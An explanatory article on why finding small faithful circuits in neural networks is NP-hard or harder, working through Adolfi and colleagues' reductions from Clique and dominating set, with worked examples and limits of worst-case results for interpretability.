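# The computational hardness of interpreting neural networks, and what it means for mechanistic interpretability

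## Circuits in neural networks and what "intractable" means

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units, called neurons, with weighted connections between them. Training adjusts those weights automatically until the network does its task well, so even its builders do not know in advance what a given neuron is for. Much of the research is a search for circuits, which are small groups of parts responsible for a particular behaviour. A fast search with reliable results would help people edit a model to make it safer, or check how it reaches its answers.

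Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, gives reasons to doubt that one method can always be both. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) made the first systematic study of the complexity of circuit search and found many versions of it intractable. "Intractable" is a technical term here, with a much narrower meaning than "hopeless".

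Suppose a network has 20 neurons between its input and its output, and we want to find which of them produced its answer to a particular input. Each neuron is either in the responsible group or out of it, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, candidate groups. A computer that tests a thousand groups a second can test them all in under 18 minutes. With n neurons there are 2^n candidate groups, which for n = 300 is about 2 × 10^90. Testing that many would take more than 10^73 years at a billion tests a second, and 300 neurons is very few, since one layer of a large language model has thousands.

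A problem can have a huge number of candidates and still be easy. The determinant of a 20-by-20 matrix is defined as a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 terms, one for every ordering of 20 things. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, computes it in a few thousand arithmetic steps without calculating each term. Similarly, there are 20^18 candidates for the cheapest network of roads connecting twenty towns (the minimum spanning tree), yet fast algorithms for finding it have existed for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reports a new one by Khanna, Putterman and Song whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the map.

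A proof that a problem is hard has to account for every possible algorithm, including those that do no searching. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, illustrates this with a joke algorithm in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). The algorithm is supposed to determine whether a network of friends contains a group of k people who all know each other. It computes the eigenvalues of the matrix that records who knows whom, then looks for two prime numbers p and q such that the pth and qth eigenvalues differ by more than 1/k. This doesn't work, but a hardness proof must rule it out, along with infinitely many other methods just as strange.

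### A network with three neurons

Adolfi and colleagues analysed the multilayer perceptron, the simplest standard architecture. Its neurons are arranged in layers. In the most common version, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain multilayer perceptrons, so results about single neurons in perceptrons are relevant to transformers too.

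A small example network has two inputs, each a switch that is on (1) or off (0), and outputs 1 when exactly one switch is on. Neuron A copies the first switch, and neuron B copies the second. Neuron C adds the two switches and subtracts 1, so it is active only when both are on. The output neuron computes A + B − 2C, and the network outputs 1 if that total is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

| First switch | Second switch | A | B | C | A + B − 2C | Answer |
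|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts (here neurons, elsewhere filters or attention heads) proposed as responsible for a behaviour. Researchers test the proposal by running the circuit without the rest of the network. If it gives the same output as the whole network, exactly or within a stated tolerance, the circuit is called faithful, or sufficient. With only the first switch on, the network outputs 1, and so does neuron A alone. Of the eight subsets of A, B and C, the four that contain A are faithful on this input, and the smallest is A by itself.

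When the second switch is also on, the network answers 0, but A alone still answers 1. A circuit is locally faithful if it matches the network on certain given inputs, and globally faithful if it matches on every possible input. In the example, the only globally faithful circuit is the whole network. Without A, the answer is wrong when only the first switch is on; without B, when only the second is on; and without C, when both are on. Someone who tested A only on inputs with the second switch off would have seen perfect agreement and might have concluded that A was the explanation. Adolfi and colleagues connect this gap between local and global faithfulness with the "interpretability illusions" that experimenters have run into, where a circuit looks faithful on a test set but fails outside it.

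Ablation means turning parts off, usually by setting their output to zero. With only the first switch on, ablating A changes the answer from 1 to 0, so A matters. Ablating C changes nothing because C was already at zero, but C can still affect the answer on this input, as patching shows. Patching replaces a part's activation with another value, often one recorded on a different input. When both switches are on, C has the value 1. Inserting that value into the run with only the first switch on lowers the total to −1 and flips the answer to 0. Doing the same with B leaves the answer at 1.

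Critics of zero-ablation object that zero is an arbitrary value and can be misleading about what a neuron does when the rest of the network is running. Adolfi and colleagues accept the criticism but still study which circuits suffice in isolation, because finding circuits by pruning a network may be justified in at least some cases. They treat patching as a separate problem.

The question "Which neurons produced this output?" is too vague for a theorem. Specifying what is given and what must be returned turns it into a query, a question precise enough to count as a computational problem. In one such query, we are given a network, an input and a number u, and must return a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on that input, or report that none exists.

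### P, NP and the level above

Complexity theorists mostly work with yes/no versions of such problems, such as whether there is a faithful circuit of at most u neurons. They measure an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. At n = 300, n^3 is 27 million, and a laptop can do that many steps in a moment. Polynomial time is a generous definition of "fast", since n^100 is also a polynomial, but it separates n^3 from 2^n.

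NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where a grid can be painful to fill in but takes seconds to check. Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a "clique" of size 300. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, but a program can quickly check every pair in a given list of 300 names. The local circuit query is in NP for the same reason. The evidence is the circuit, and checking it means running the circuit and the network once each and comparing the outputs.

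The class coNP consists of questions for which a "no" answer has short evidence. One example is "Does this circuit agree with the network on every input?" A single input on which the two disagree proves that the answer is "no", as the input with both switches on did for neuron A. In general, no short proof of a "yes" is known, and checking every case for a network with 300 on/off inputs would mean testing 2^300 combinations. Robustness questions have the same form. To refute the claim that a network's answer stays the same after the loss of any five neurons, it is enough to show five whose loss changes the answer.

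A reduction from problem X to problem Y converts any instance of X, in polynomial time, into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for Y would also give a fast algorithm for X. For example, suppose we want to find 300 users of whom no two are friends. We can build a new graph that connects two users exactly when they are not friends, then look for a clique of 300 users in it. An algorithm that finds cliques can therefore also find groups of mutual strangers.

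A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The usual starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true/false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has the form "a or b or c", where a, b and c are each a variable or its negation. Tens of thousands of problems, including Clique, are equivalent to 3-SAT in this sense, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none do. A new problem is shown to be NP-hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem to it. For example, translating Clique into circuit search shows that circuit search is at least as hard as Clique, but translating circuit search into 3-SAT shows only that circuit search is no harder than 3-SAT.

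A global query, such as "Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that matches the network on all inputs?", adds a further difficulty because one run is no longer enough to check a candidate circuit. The check must cover every input, which makes it a coNP question itself. Problems of this form, "there exists a circuit such that, for all inputs, the outputs agree", belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p"), which is one level above NP and coNP and which most theorists expect to be strictly larger than either. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the local query about small faithful circuits is NP-complete and the global one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so software for NP-complete problems applies directly only to the local query.

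### What a worst-case result leaves open

In these theorems, "intractable" means that no polynomial-time algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, unless P = NP. The theorems are worst-case results, so they hold whether a fast algorithm fails on many networks or only on contrived ones that no training run would produce. They describe how running time grows with input size, so the 20-neuron search above takes 18 minutes whatever complexity class the problem belongs to.

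Adolfi and colleagues give two reasons to defend their worst-case approach. The first, which is solid, is that researchers know too little about the structure of real networks to justify more favorable assumptions. The second is that existing methods have returned unfaithful or inconsistent circuits in experiments, which suggests to them that the problem is no easier in practice than the theory implies. This reason is weaker, because a poor method can fail even on an easy problem.

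The results also depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which means that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. Most computer scientists believe this, but no one has proved it. Computational Complexity's post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives reasons for the belief, including the long failure to find a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem and the fact that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would yield one for every problem in NP. According to the post, the first reason is not mathematical evidence, and the second is more compelling but still not a proof.

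The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Results that rested only on this hypothesis no longer have a proof, although they may still be true, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Results that rest on P ≠ NP still stand, since the new running time is far above any polynomial.

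The refutation makes no practical difference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Theorems about how running time grows can therefore make real instances look easier than they are, as well as harder.

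### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The closest thing to progress had come on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, both formally checked in the proof language Lean. This result concerns algebraic circuits, which build polynomials from variables and constants by addition and multiplication and are unrelated to the circuits studied in interpretability. Roughly, VP contains the polynomials that have circuits of polynomial size, and VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials.

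The test case is the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every term has a plus sign. The determinant is in VP, but computing the permanent is as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0. Since n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n, this bound eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

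This does not settle P versus NP, because an algorithm on an ordinary computer can do more than add and multiply. It can also read single bits and choose its next step based on them. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives an example of how much the two settings can differ. Deciding whether a very shallow circuit of ANDs and ORs can output "true" is NP-complete, but a fast randomised algorithm can tell whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero.

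Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Basu and Sabin report that two days after those proofs, he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog on 3 December that he does not expect people or machines to prove it in his lifetime.

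Settling whether P = NP would not by itself settle whether interpreting neural networks is feasible in practice. A proof of P ≠ NP would make the hardness theorems unconditional, but they would still be worst-case statements, compatible, in Fortnow's words, with solvers that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". A proof of P = NP might come with an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems, however, would find the smallest locally faithful circuit in any network of manageable size, and nested calls to it would in principle answer the global queries too. Researchers would still have to make sense of the circuits.

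## Why finding a small faithful circuit is NP-hard

The central theorem of Adolfi and colleagues is about the local query from the previous section, which they call Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit. Given a multilayer perceptron M, an input x and a size limit u, the task is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x), or report that none exists.

A circuit keeps all of M's connections between the chosen neurons and drops the rest, which has the same effect as setting the discarded neurons to zero. The input and output neurons must stay, and they count towards u. In the three-neuron example, the circuit made of neuron A therefore has size four, counting the two switches and the output neuron.

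The yes/no version is in NP because running C and M once each is enough to check a proposed circuit. Adolfi and colleagues reduce Clique to it, which shows that it is also NP-hard and therefore NP-complete.

### A network built from a friendship graph

The reduction takes any group of people, a record of who is friends with whom, and a number k. It produces a perceptron that has a small faithful circuit if k of the people are all friends with each other, and has none otherwise. The perceptron has four layers:

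- One input neuron, which receives the value 1.
- One neuron for each person, which copies the input, so all of these neurons have the value 1.
- One neuron for each friendship, which adds the neurons of the two friends and subtracts 1. It is active only if both friends' neurons are present.
- One output neuron, which adds up the friendship neurons and subtracts k(k − 1)/2 − 1. The answer is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise.

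A group of k people contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the answer is 1 when at least that many friendship neurons are active. The size limit u is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, which allows one neuron for each pair, one for each person, and the input and output neurons.

Take five people, P, Q, R, S and T, with the friendships PQ, PR, QR, RS and ST, and let k be 3. The network has 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 neurons, the output neuron subtracts 2, and the size limit is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Here is what the whole network and four of its circuits do:

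| People kept | Friendship neurons kept | Active friendship neurons | Total at the output | Answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S, T | all five | 5 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| P, Q, R | PQ, PR, QR | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Q, R, S, T | QR, RS, ST | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| R, S, T | QR, RS, ST | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| R, S, T | RS, ST | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The circuit for P, Q and R, the only clique of size three, gives the right answer within the limit. The circuit for the chain from Q to T also gives the right answer, but its three friendships involve four people, and the fourth person's neuron puts it over the limit. Removing Q's neuron brings the size back to 8 but switches off the QR neuron.

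Now suppose P is friends with T instead of Q. There are still five friendships and the whole network still outputs 1, but no three people are all friends with one another. Any three friendships therefore involve at least four people, so the smallest faithful circuit has nine neurons and the answer to the query is "no".

The same argument works for every k. A circuit that outputs 1 needs at least k(k − 1)/2 active friendship neurons. Since k − 1 people form only (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 pairs, it also needs the neurons of at least k people. Together with the input and output neurons, these reach the size limit, so the circuit must contain the neurons of exactly k people, and every pair of them must be friends. Conversely, any k mutual friends give a circuit of exactly the permitted size.

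Graphs with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 friendships need separate treatment, because the whole network then outputs 0 and a circuit with only the input and output neurons matches it. These graphs are easy to recognise and cannot contain the clique, so the reduction can replace them with any fixed instance whose answer is "no".

The network is quick to write down, because n people and m friendships give n + m + 2 neurons. To look for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, we would build the network for all of Facebook and search for a faithful circuit of at most 45,152 neurons. A fast algorithm for the circuit query would therefore give a fast algorithm for Clique, and so for every problem in NP.

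Every connection in this network has weight 1, and we know from its construction what each neuron stands for. The difficulty is entirely in choosing which neurons to keep, so a perfect label for every neuron would not remove it.

### Why the global problem is harder

The global version drops x from the instance and requires C and M to agree on every possible input. The friendship network shows that this version is NP-hard too. It has one input neuron, so its only possible inputs are 0 and 1. On input 0, the network and all its circuits output 0, so the two versions have the same solutions.

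Checking a circuit is still easy with only two inputs, though. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete by starting from a different problem, about lists of conditions that cover every case. Suppose there are two switches, x and y, and four conditions: "x is on", "x is off", "y is off" and "both are on". At least one condition holds however the switches are set. The conditions "x is on" and "x is off" are enough to cover every case by themselves, while "x is off" and "y is off" miss only the case where both switches are on.

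In the general problem there are many switches, and each condition fixes the positions of three of them. Deciding whether some k of the conditions still cover every case is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The reduction builds a network with three neurons for each switch (an input neuron, one for "on" and one for "off") and two neurons for each condition. The network outputs 1 if any condition holds. All the "on" and "off" neurons feed into one more neuron, which blocks the output on some input if any of them is missing. A globally faithful circuit can therefore save neurons only by dropping conditions.

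The full list of conditions covers every case, so the whole network outputs 1 on every input. A circuit with k conditions is faithful if those k also cover every case. Confirming this means showing that none of the 2^n settings of the n switches is left uncovered. That check alone is coNP-complete, and we also have to search for a set of k conditions that passes it.

This network also shows how narrow the notion of a circuit is, since a circuit may drop neurons but not change them. "It always answers 1" fully describes the network's behaviour, and a single neuron could produce that behaviour, but it would need a different constant from the one in M. Allowing arbitrary replacement networks does not make minimisation easy in general. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that finding the fewest neurons that can compute a given function is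 also NP-hard.

### Circuits that fail outside the test set

A circuit can agree with a network on almost every input and still be globally unfaithful. In the three-neuron example, neuron C was active only when both switches were on. In a network with 30 switches, a similar neuron might change the answer only when all 30 are on. A circuit without that neuron would give the right answer on all but one of the 1,073,741,824 inputs, and a million random tests would have about one chance in a thousand of catching the error.

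Adolfi and colleagues infer that the difference in complexity between the local and global problems "partly explains" the interpretability illusions seen in experiments. Their theorem is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. If someone chooses a circuit because it matches the network on certain inputs, there is no reason to expect it to match on others, even if P equalled NP and the best global circuit were easy to find. In the three-neuron example, trying all eight subsets quickly finds the global circuit, but A alone still fails when both switches are on. The theorem also compares the hardest instances of the two problems, and nobody has shown that the networks in these experiments are hard instances.

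One of the two studies they cite for these illusions, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023), used dimensionality reduction and clustering to simplify models' internal representations, and did not search for circuits. The models were transformers trained on small controlled tasks, such as balancing brackets and completing code. The simplified models were closer to the originals on familiar kinds of input than on tests of generalisation. In some cases the simplified model generalised better than the original, which is also a failure of faithfulness.

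A more recent experiment suggests a different explanation. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of each of four language tasks and searched for a circuit on each version separately. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a given box. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a run with all the components ablated. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Across 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on each other's version in only 43 pairs. Just one of them did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

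Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of what people regard as one task. If so, the first circuit may have described one mechanism well, and the mistake was to expect it to cover the others. Test sets of 200 prompts were enough to reveal the mismatch, without an exponential search.

Complexity matters more for ruling out such failures. Checking a circuit against every input is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time procedure can do it for all networks unless P = NP. Testing more examples may not be an adequate substitute. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) studies how many examples a tester needs to be sure which function a transformer computes, when the tester sees only its inputs and outputs. For some functions, a polynomial number is enough within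 one class of transformers, but the same functions can need exponentially many once the class allows one more attention head and slightly wider internal vectors. This result does not apply directly to people who study circuits, because they can also inspect the weights.

### From brains to perceptrons

The first proofs of this kind were about animals' neural circuits. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, imagined a neuroscientist who knows an animal's complete wiring diagram and can stimulate or silence any set of its neurons while watching for a certain behaviour. He listed six questions that anyone with a comprehensive understanding should be able to answer, three about sets of neurons that are sufficient for the behaviour and three about sets that are necessary for it. He showed that all six are hard unless P = NP.

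His main construction also starts from Clique. Each person becomes a neuron, and each friendship becomes a two-way connection. The construction adds a sensory neuron at one end and a motor neuron at the other. A signal from the sensory neuron makes all the people's neurons fire once. When only k of them are working, the motor neuron responds only if all k fire a second time. To do that, each needs input from k − 1 others, so the k people must all be friends with one another. A perceptron has no two-way connections and no second round of firing, so the later proof gives each friendship its own neuron.

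Ramaswamy stated his result more strongly than the reduction justifies. He concluded that, unless P = NP, no general method can always succeed with a sub-exponential number of experiments. But P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and some NP-complete problems have algorithms that are slower than polynomial but still sub-exponential. An example is finding a large set of nodes, no two of them connected, in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. The reduction also limits computation time rather than the number of experiments, so a method could still need few experiments but take a very long time to plan them.

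He acknowledged that his analysis covers only the worst case, though he found it worrying that the hard circuits look so simple. He also pointed to a practical limit, independent of whether P equals NP. Most animals he considered have more neurons than there are seconds in an average lifespan, so a scientist running one experiment per second would run out of time before testing each neuron once. An easier goal is to find a sufficient circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be indispensable. His method would need only about 40 experiments to do this in a brain with a hundred billion neurons.

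Adolfi and van Rooij extended this work in 2023 in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, arguing that finding a sufficient circuit remains intrinsically demanding even with a complete map of the network and full freedom to observe and disturb it. Like Ramaswamy, they modelled networks as general graphs, and Adolfi and colleagues later wrote that such results cannot inform circuit discovery in artificial networks.

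In a cognitive-science paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) used the friendship network described above to prove that both the local and the global problem are NP-hard for perceptrons. They were challenging what they called "folklore", the belief that artificial networks offer a shortcut to theories of the mind because, unlike brains, they can be fully inspected and manipulated. They concluded that full access does not by itself make questions about a network efficient to answer, and that its value may be overstated. The 2025 paper placed the local problem in NP and the global one at the level above, and also covered many other queries.

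The proof supports the first conclusion, since the query is hard even though the friendship network is completely transparent. It does not establish the further suggestion that access is overrated. An artificial network does not die, and a computer can run it millions of times with any neurons switched off. This does not change the problem's complexity class, but it removes the limit that Ramaswamy calculated from lifespans.

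### What the proof assumes

The weights in these networks come from the reduction, not from training. Whether trained networks are similarly hard is a separate question, which a later section discusses. Some of the other assumptions matter less than they seem to.

The local proof uses a single input with the value 1. Giving the input neuron a weight of 0 and a constant of 1 makes its value 1 whatever it receives, so the local theorem also holds for networks with real-valued inputs. The Σ₂ᵖ construction, however, uses inputs of 0 and 1 to represent the positions of switches.

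Rounding the output to 0 or 1 is a more substantial simplification. It makes a nearly empty circuit faithful whenever the friendship network outputs 0, and it hides differences in the size of the output. Without rounding, the 12-neuron network in the example would output 3 and the circuit for P, Q and R would output 1, so that circuit would no longer be faithful.

Adding two neurons before the output repairs the proof. One computes the number of active friendships minus 2 and the other computes that number minus 3, with negative results set to zero as usual. The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. The whole network now outputs 3 − 2 = 1. A circuit with P, Q, R, their three friendships and the first new neuron also outputs 1, with nine neurons in all. With fewer than three active friendships, the output cannot exceed 0. A faithful circuit of nine neurons therefore exists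 only if there is a clique of three, and the same change works for any k.

A circuit without enough friendships is wrong by at least 1, so the problem stays hard even if the circuit only has to come within 0.5 of the network's output. Adolfi and colleagues note that continuous outputs do not necessarily change the complexity, and they suggest studying approximate agreement in future work.

The theorem assumes that a circuit's units are individual neurons and that neurons outside the circuit are deleted. A method that keeps or discards neurons in whole groups, or replaces discarded activations with averages, solves a different problem that needs its own analysis.

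### What carries over to transformers

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with small perceptrons that process each position. Adolfi and colleagues say that their results transfer to transformers "to some extent", because searching for circuits of neurons in a transformer includes searching inside its perceptrons.

In a simple version of the argument, all the attention weights are zero, the people's neurons are in one perceptron, the friendship neurons are in the next, and the output adds up the friendships. If the transformer uses the same kind of neuron as the friendship network and does not rescale its activations between layers, the query has the same answer as before. An algorithm that answered the query quickly for every such transformer would then solve Clique quickly. Many real transformers use smoother neurons and rescale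 their activations, so a full proof for them would have to deal with both.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a circuit of about 100 perceptron neurons is enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. This is consistent with the theorem. Their method finds a small set of neurons that works, but it does not guarantee that the set is the smallest, and it does not have to succeed on every possible network.

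Many other studies use different units. Rai and colleagues count attention heads, whole perceptron layers and the connections between them as the parts of a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses neurons, but also individual channels in the attention layers and in the pathway that carries information from layer to layer. The neuron theorem does not settle how hard it is to find circuits made of these other units.

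Coarser units make the search space smaller, but it remains large. GPT-2 Small, which Rai and colleagues studied, has 144 attention heads and 12 perceptron layers, which gives 2^156, or about 9 × 10^46, possible subsets, without counting the choices of connections. But a large search space doesn't prove that a problem is hard, as the minimum spanning tree shows. To show that finding a circuit of heads is NP-hard, someone would have to encode a problem such as Clique in the heads themselves.

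## How far the hardness reaches, and which questions escape it

Researchers ask many questions about a network's parts, not only which small circuit is sufficient. Adolfi and colleagues turned a range of these questions into queries and classified their computational complexity for multilayer perceptrons. In the table, "u neurons" is short for "a set of at most u neurons".

| Query | What it asks | On given inputs | On every possible input |
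|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Do some u neurons give the network's answer by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation | Does removing some u neurons change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | Does fixing some u neurons at a given value change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | Does copying the values of some u neurons from another input give that input's answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
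| Necessary circuit | Do some u neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Does the answer survive the removal of any u neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting | How many sufficient circuits have at most u neurons? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Concept neurons | Which neurons respond to one set of examples and not to another? | polynomial time | open |
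| Quasi-minimal circuit | Which faithful circuit has at least one part that we know it cannot lose? | polynomial time | open |

The problems marked NP-hard all belong to Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody has shown whether they are among the hardest problems in that class.

Ablation and necessity are easy to confuse. Ablating a circuit shows whether the rest of the network, run as a whole, gives a different answer. Even if it does, a smaller circuit inside the rest may still give the right one. A necessary circuit includes at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit, so removing it leaves no sufficient circuit intact. Every sufficient circuit contains the output neuron, so necessity is an interesting question only for the neurons between input and output.

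Adolfi and colleagues studied counting because a heuristic is more likely to find a good circuit if many exist. The class #P (read "sharp-P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Anyone who knows the count also knows whether a solution exists, so counting is at least as hard as deciding. A fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ.

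One hardness proof for ablation starts from the question of whether we can choose k people from a group so that everyone else in it is a friend of at least one of them. Graph theorists call the chosen people a dominating set, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. We can use the five people from the previous section, with the friendships PQ, PR, QR, RS and ST. For each person, the network has a person neuron, which is always active unless it is ablated, and a group neuron, which is active only if the person neurons of that person and all their friends are active. The network outputs 1 only if no group neuron is active, so at first it outputs 0.

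To change the answer, we have to silence all five group neurons. Removing R's person neuron silences the groups of P, Q, R and S, and removing S's person neuron silences the remaining group, T's. No single removal is enough, so the smallest set of neurons that changes the answer has two members, the same number as the smallest dominating set. Removing a group neuron directly silences only that group, so it is never better than removing the same person's person neuron. Fixing person neurons at zero has the same effect as removing them, so the argument also applies to clamping, and a similar network extends it to patching.

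### Small circuits in shallow networks

A hard problem can become manageable if some feature of its instances is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in a quantity k if some algorithm solves it in f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the size of the instance, c is a constant and f can be any function, however fast it grows. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, an algorithm with a running time of 2^k × n takes about a million steps, while one with a running time of n^k takes 10^30.

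Adolfi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, circuit search is not fixed-parameter tractable in the depth of the network or the size of the requested circuit. The result relies on a class called W[1], which plays the role for fixed-parameter tractability that NP plays for polynomial time. A W[1]-hard problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm unless every problem in W[1] has one. Clique, for example, is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the size k of the clique.

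The friendship network from the previous section shows that this hardness extends to circuits. However many people the network represents, it has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and connections of weight 1. The largest constant and the size limit for the circuit depend only on k. An algorithm that was fast whenever all these quantities were small would therefore give a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique. Only the width of the network grows with the number of people. Exhaustive search is feasible if depth and width are both small, but then the whole network is small.

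Ablation, clamping, necessary circuits and robustness are hard in the same way, each for a similar list of parameters. Patching is W[2]-hard, and most theorists expect W[2] to be larger than W[1].

Finding very small circuits can still be feasible despite these results. For any fixed circuit size, testing every candidate takes polynomial time, but the exponent rises with the size. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 8 × 10^17 sets of five neurons. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 26 years, and adding a sixth neuron to each set would multiply that time by more than 1,000. A fixed-parameter algorithm would avoid this growth in the exponent.

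The assumption here, that W[1] contains problems with no fixed-parameter algorithm, is stronger than P ≠ NP and, like it, unproved.

### Settling for a nearly smallest circuit

Someone who cannot find the smallest circuit might accept one that is slightly too large. An additive guarantee limits the excess to a fixed number of neurons, whatever the size of the network, while a multiplicative guarantee limits it to a fixed proportion of the smallest circuit. If the smallest circuit has 100 neurons, an additive guarantee of 5 allows up to 105, and a multiplicative guarantee of 10% allows up to 110. Some NP-hard problems have an approximation scheme, a family of polynomial-time algorithms that get as close to the optimum as we like, with closer approximations taking more computing time.

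Adolfi and colleagues show that, under the same assumption about W[1], no polynomial-time algorithm for ablation, clamping or patching can guarantee a set within a constant factor of the smallest, whether that factor is ten or a thousand. Dominating sets are already known to be this hard to approximate, and in the network with person and group neurons, each set that changes the answer is the same size as the dominating set it corresponds to. Necessary circuits are equally hard to approximate, unless P = NP.

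For sufficient circuits, the paper rules out only an approximation scheme and additive guarantees, so its theorem would still allow an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice the minimum size. The published proof also has a gap. It uses neurons that are active unless another neuron switches them off. These neurons stay active when a circuit drops the neurons that feed them, so the network has a much smaller faithful circuit than the proof assumes.

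A different network closes the gap and gives a stronger result. It replaces each person neuron with a long chain of neurons, each of which copies the one before. Each person also has an output neuron, which outputs 1 if that person's chain or any friend's chain is active. Every output of the full network is 1, so a faithful circuit has to keep complete chains for a dominating set. If the chains are long enough, they account for nearly all the neurons in the circuit. An algorithm that found a circuit within a constant factor of the smallest size would then also find a dominating set within about the same factor of the smallest.

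In all these results, only the number of neurons is approximate, and the circuit must still give exactly the right answer. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a small circuit whose output is only close to the network's, which is what many experimenters want. The previous section showed that the problem stays NP-hard for the friendship network with a tolerance of 0.5, but that result does not cover looser measures of agreement, such as an average over many inputs.

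### Algorithms that sometimes fail

Adolfi and colleagues also consider three kinds of algorithm that may fail occasionally:

- An algorithm that always runs in polynomial time and gives a wrong answer on only a small number of instances.
- A randomised algorithm that always runs in polynomial time and is right with high probability on each instance.
- A randomised algorithm that is always right and finishes in polynomial time with high probability.

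They state that none of these is possible for their hard queries. The proof is a short sketch that relies on Wareham's *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022), a paper about designing robot teams. Wareham's argument also applies here because it depends only on a problem being NP-hard.

Wareham's result for randomised algorithms assumes P = BPP as well as P ≠ NP. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and most theorists believe that it equals P. If so, a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem would imply a polynomial-time deterministic one. The chance of error comes from the algorithm's random choices, so the algorithm must have a high probability of success on every network, however contrived.

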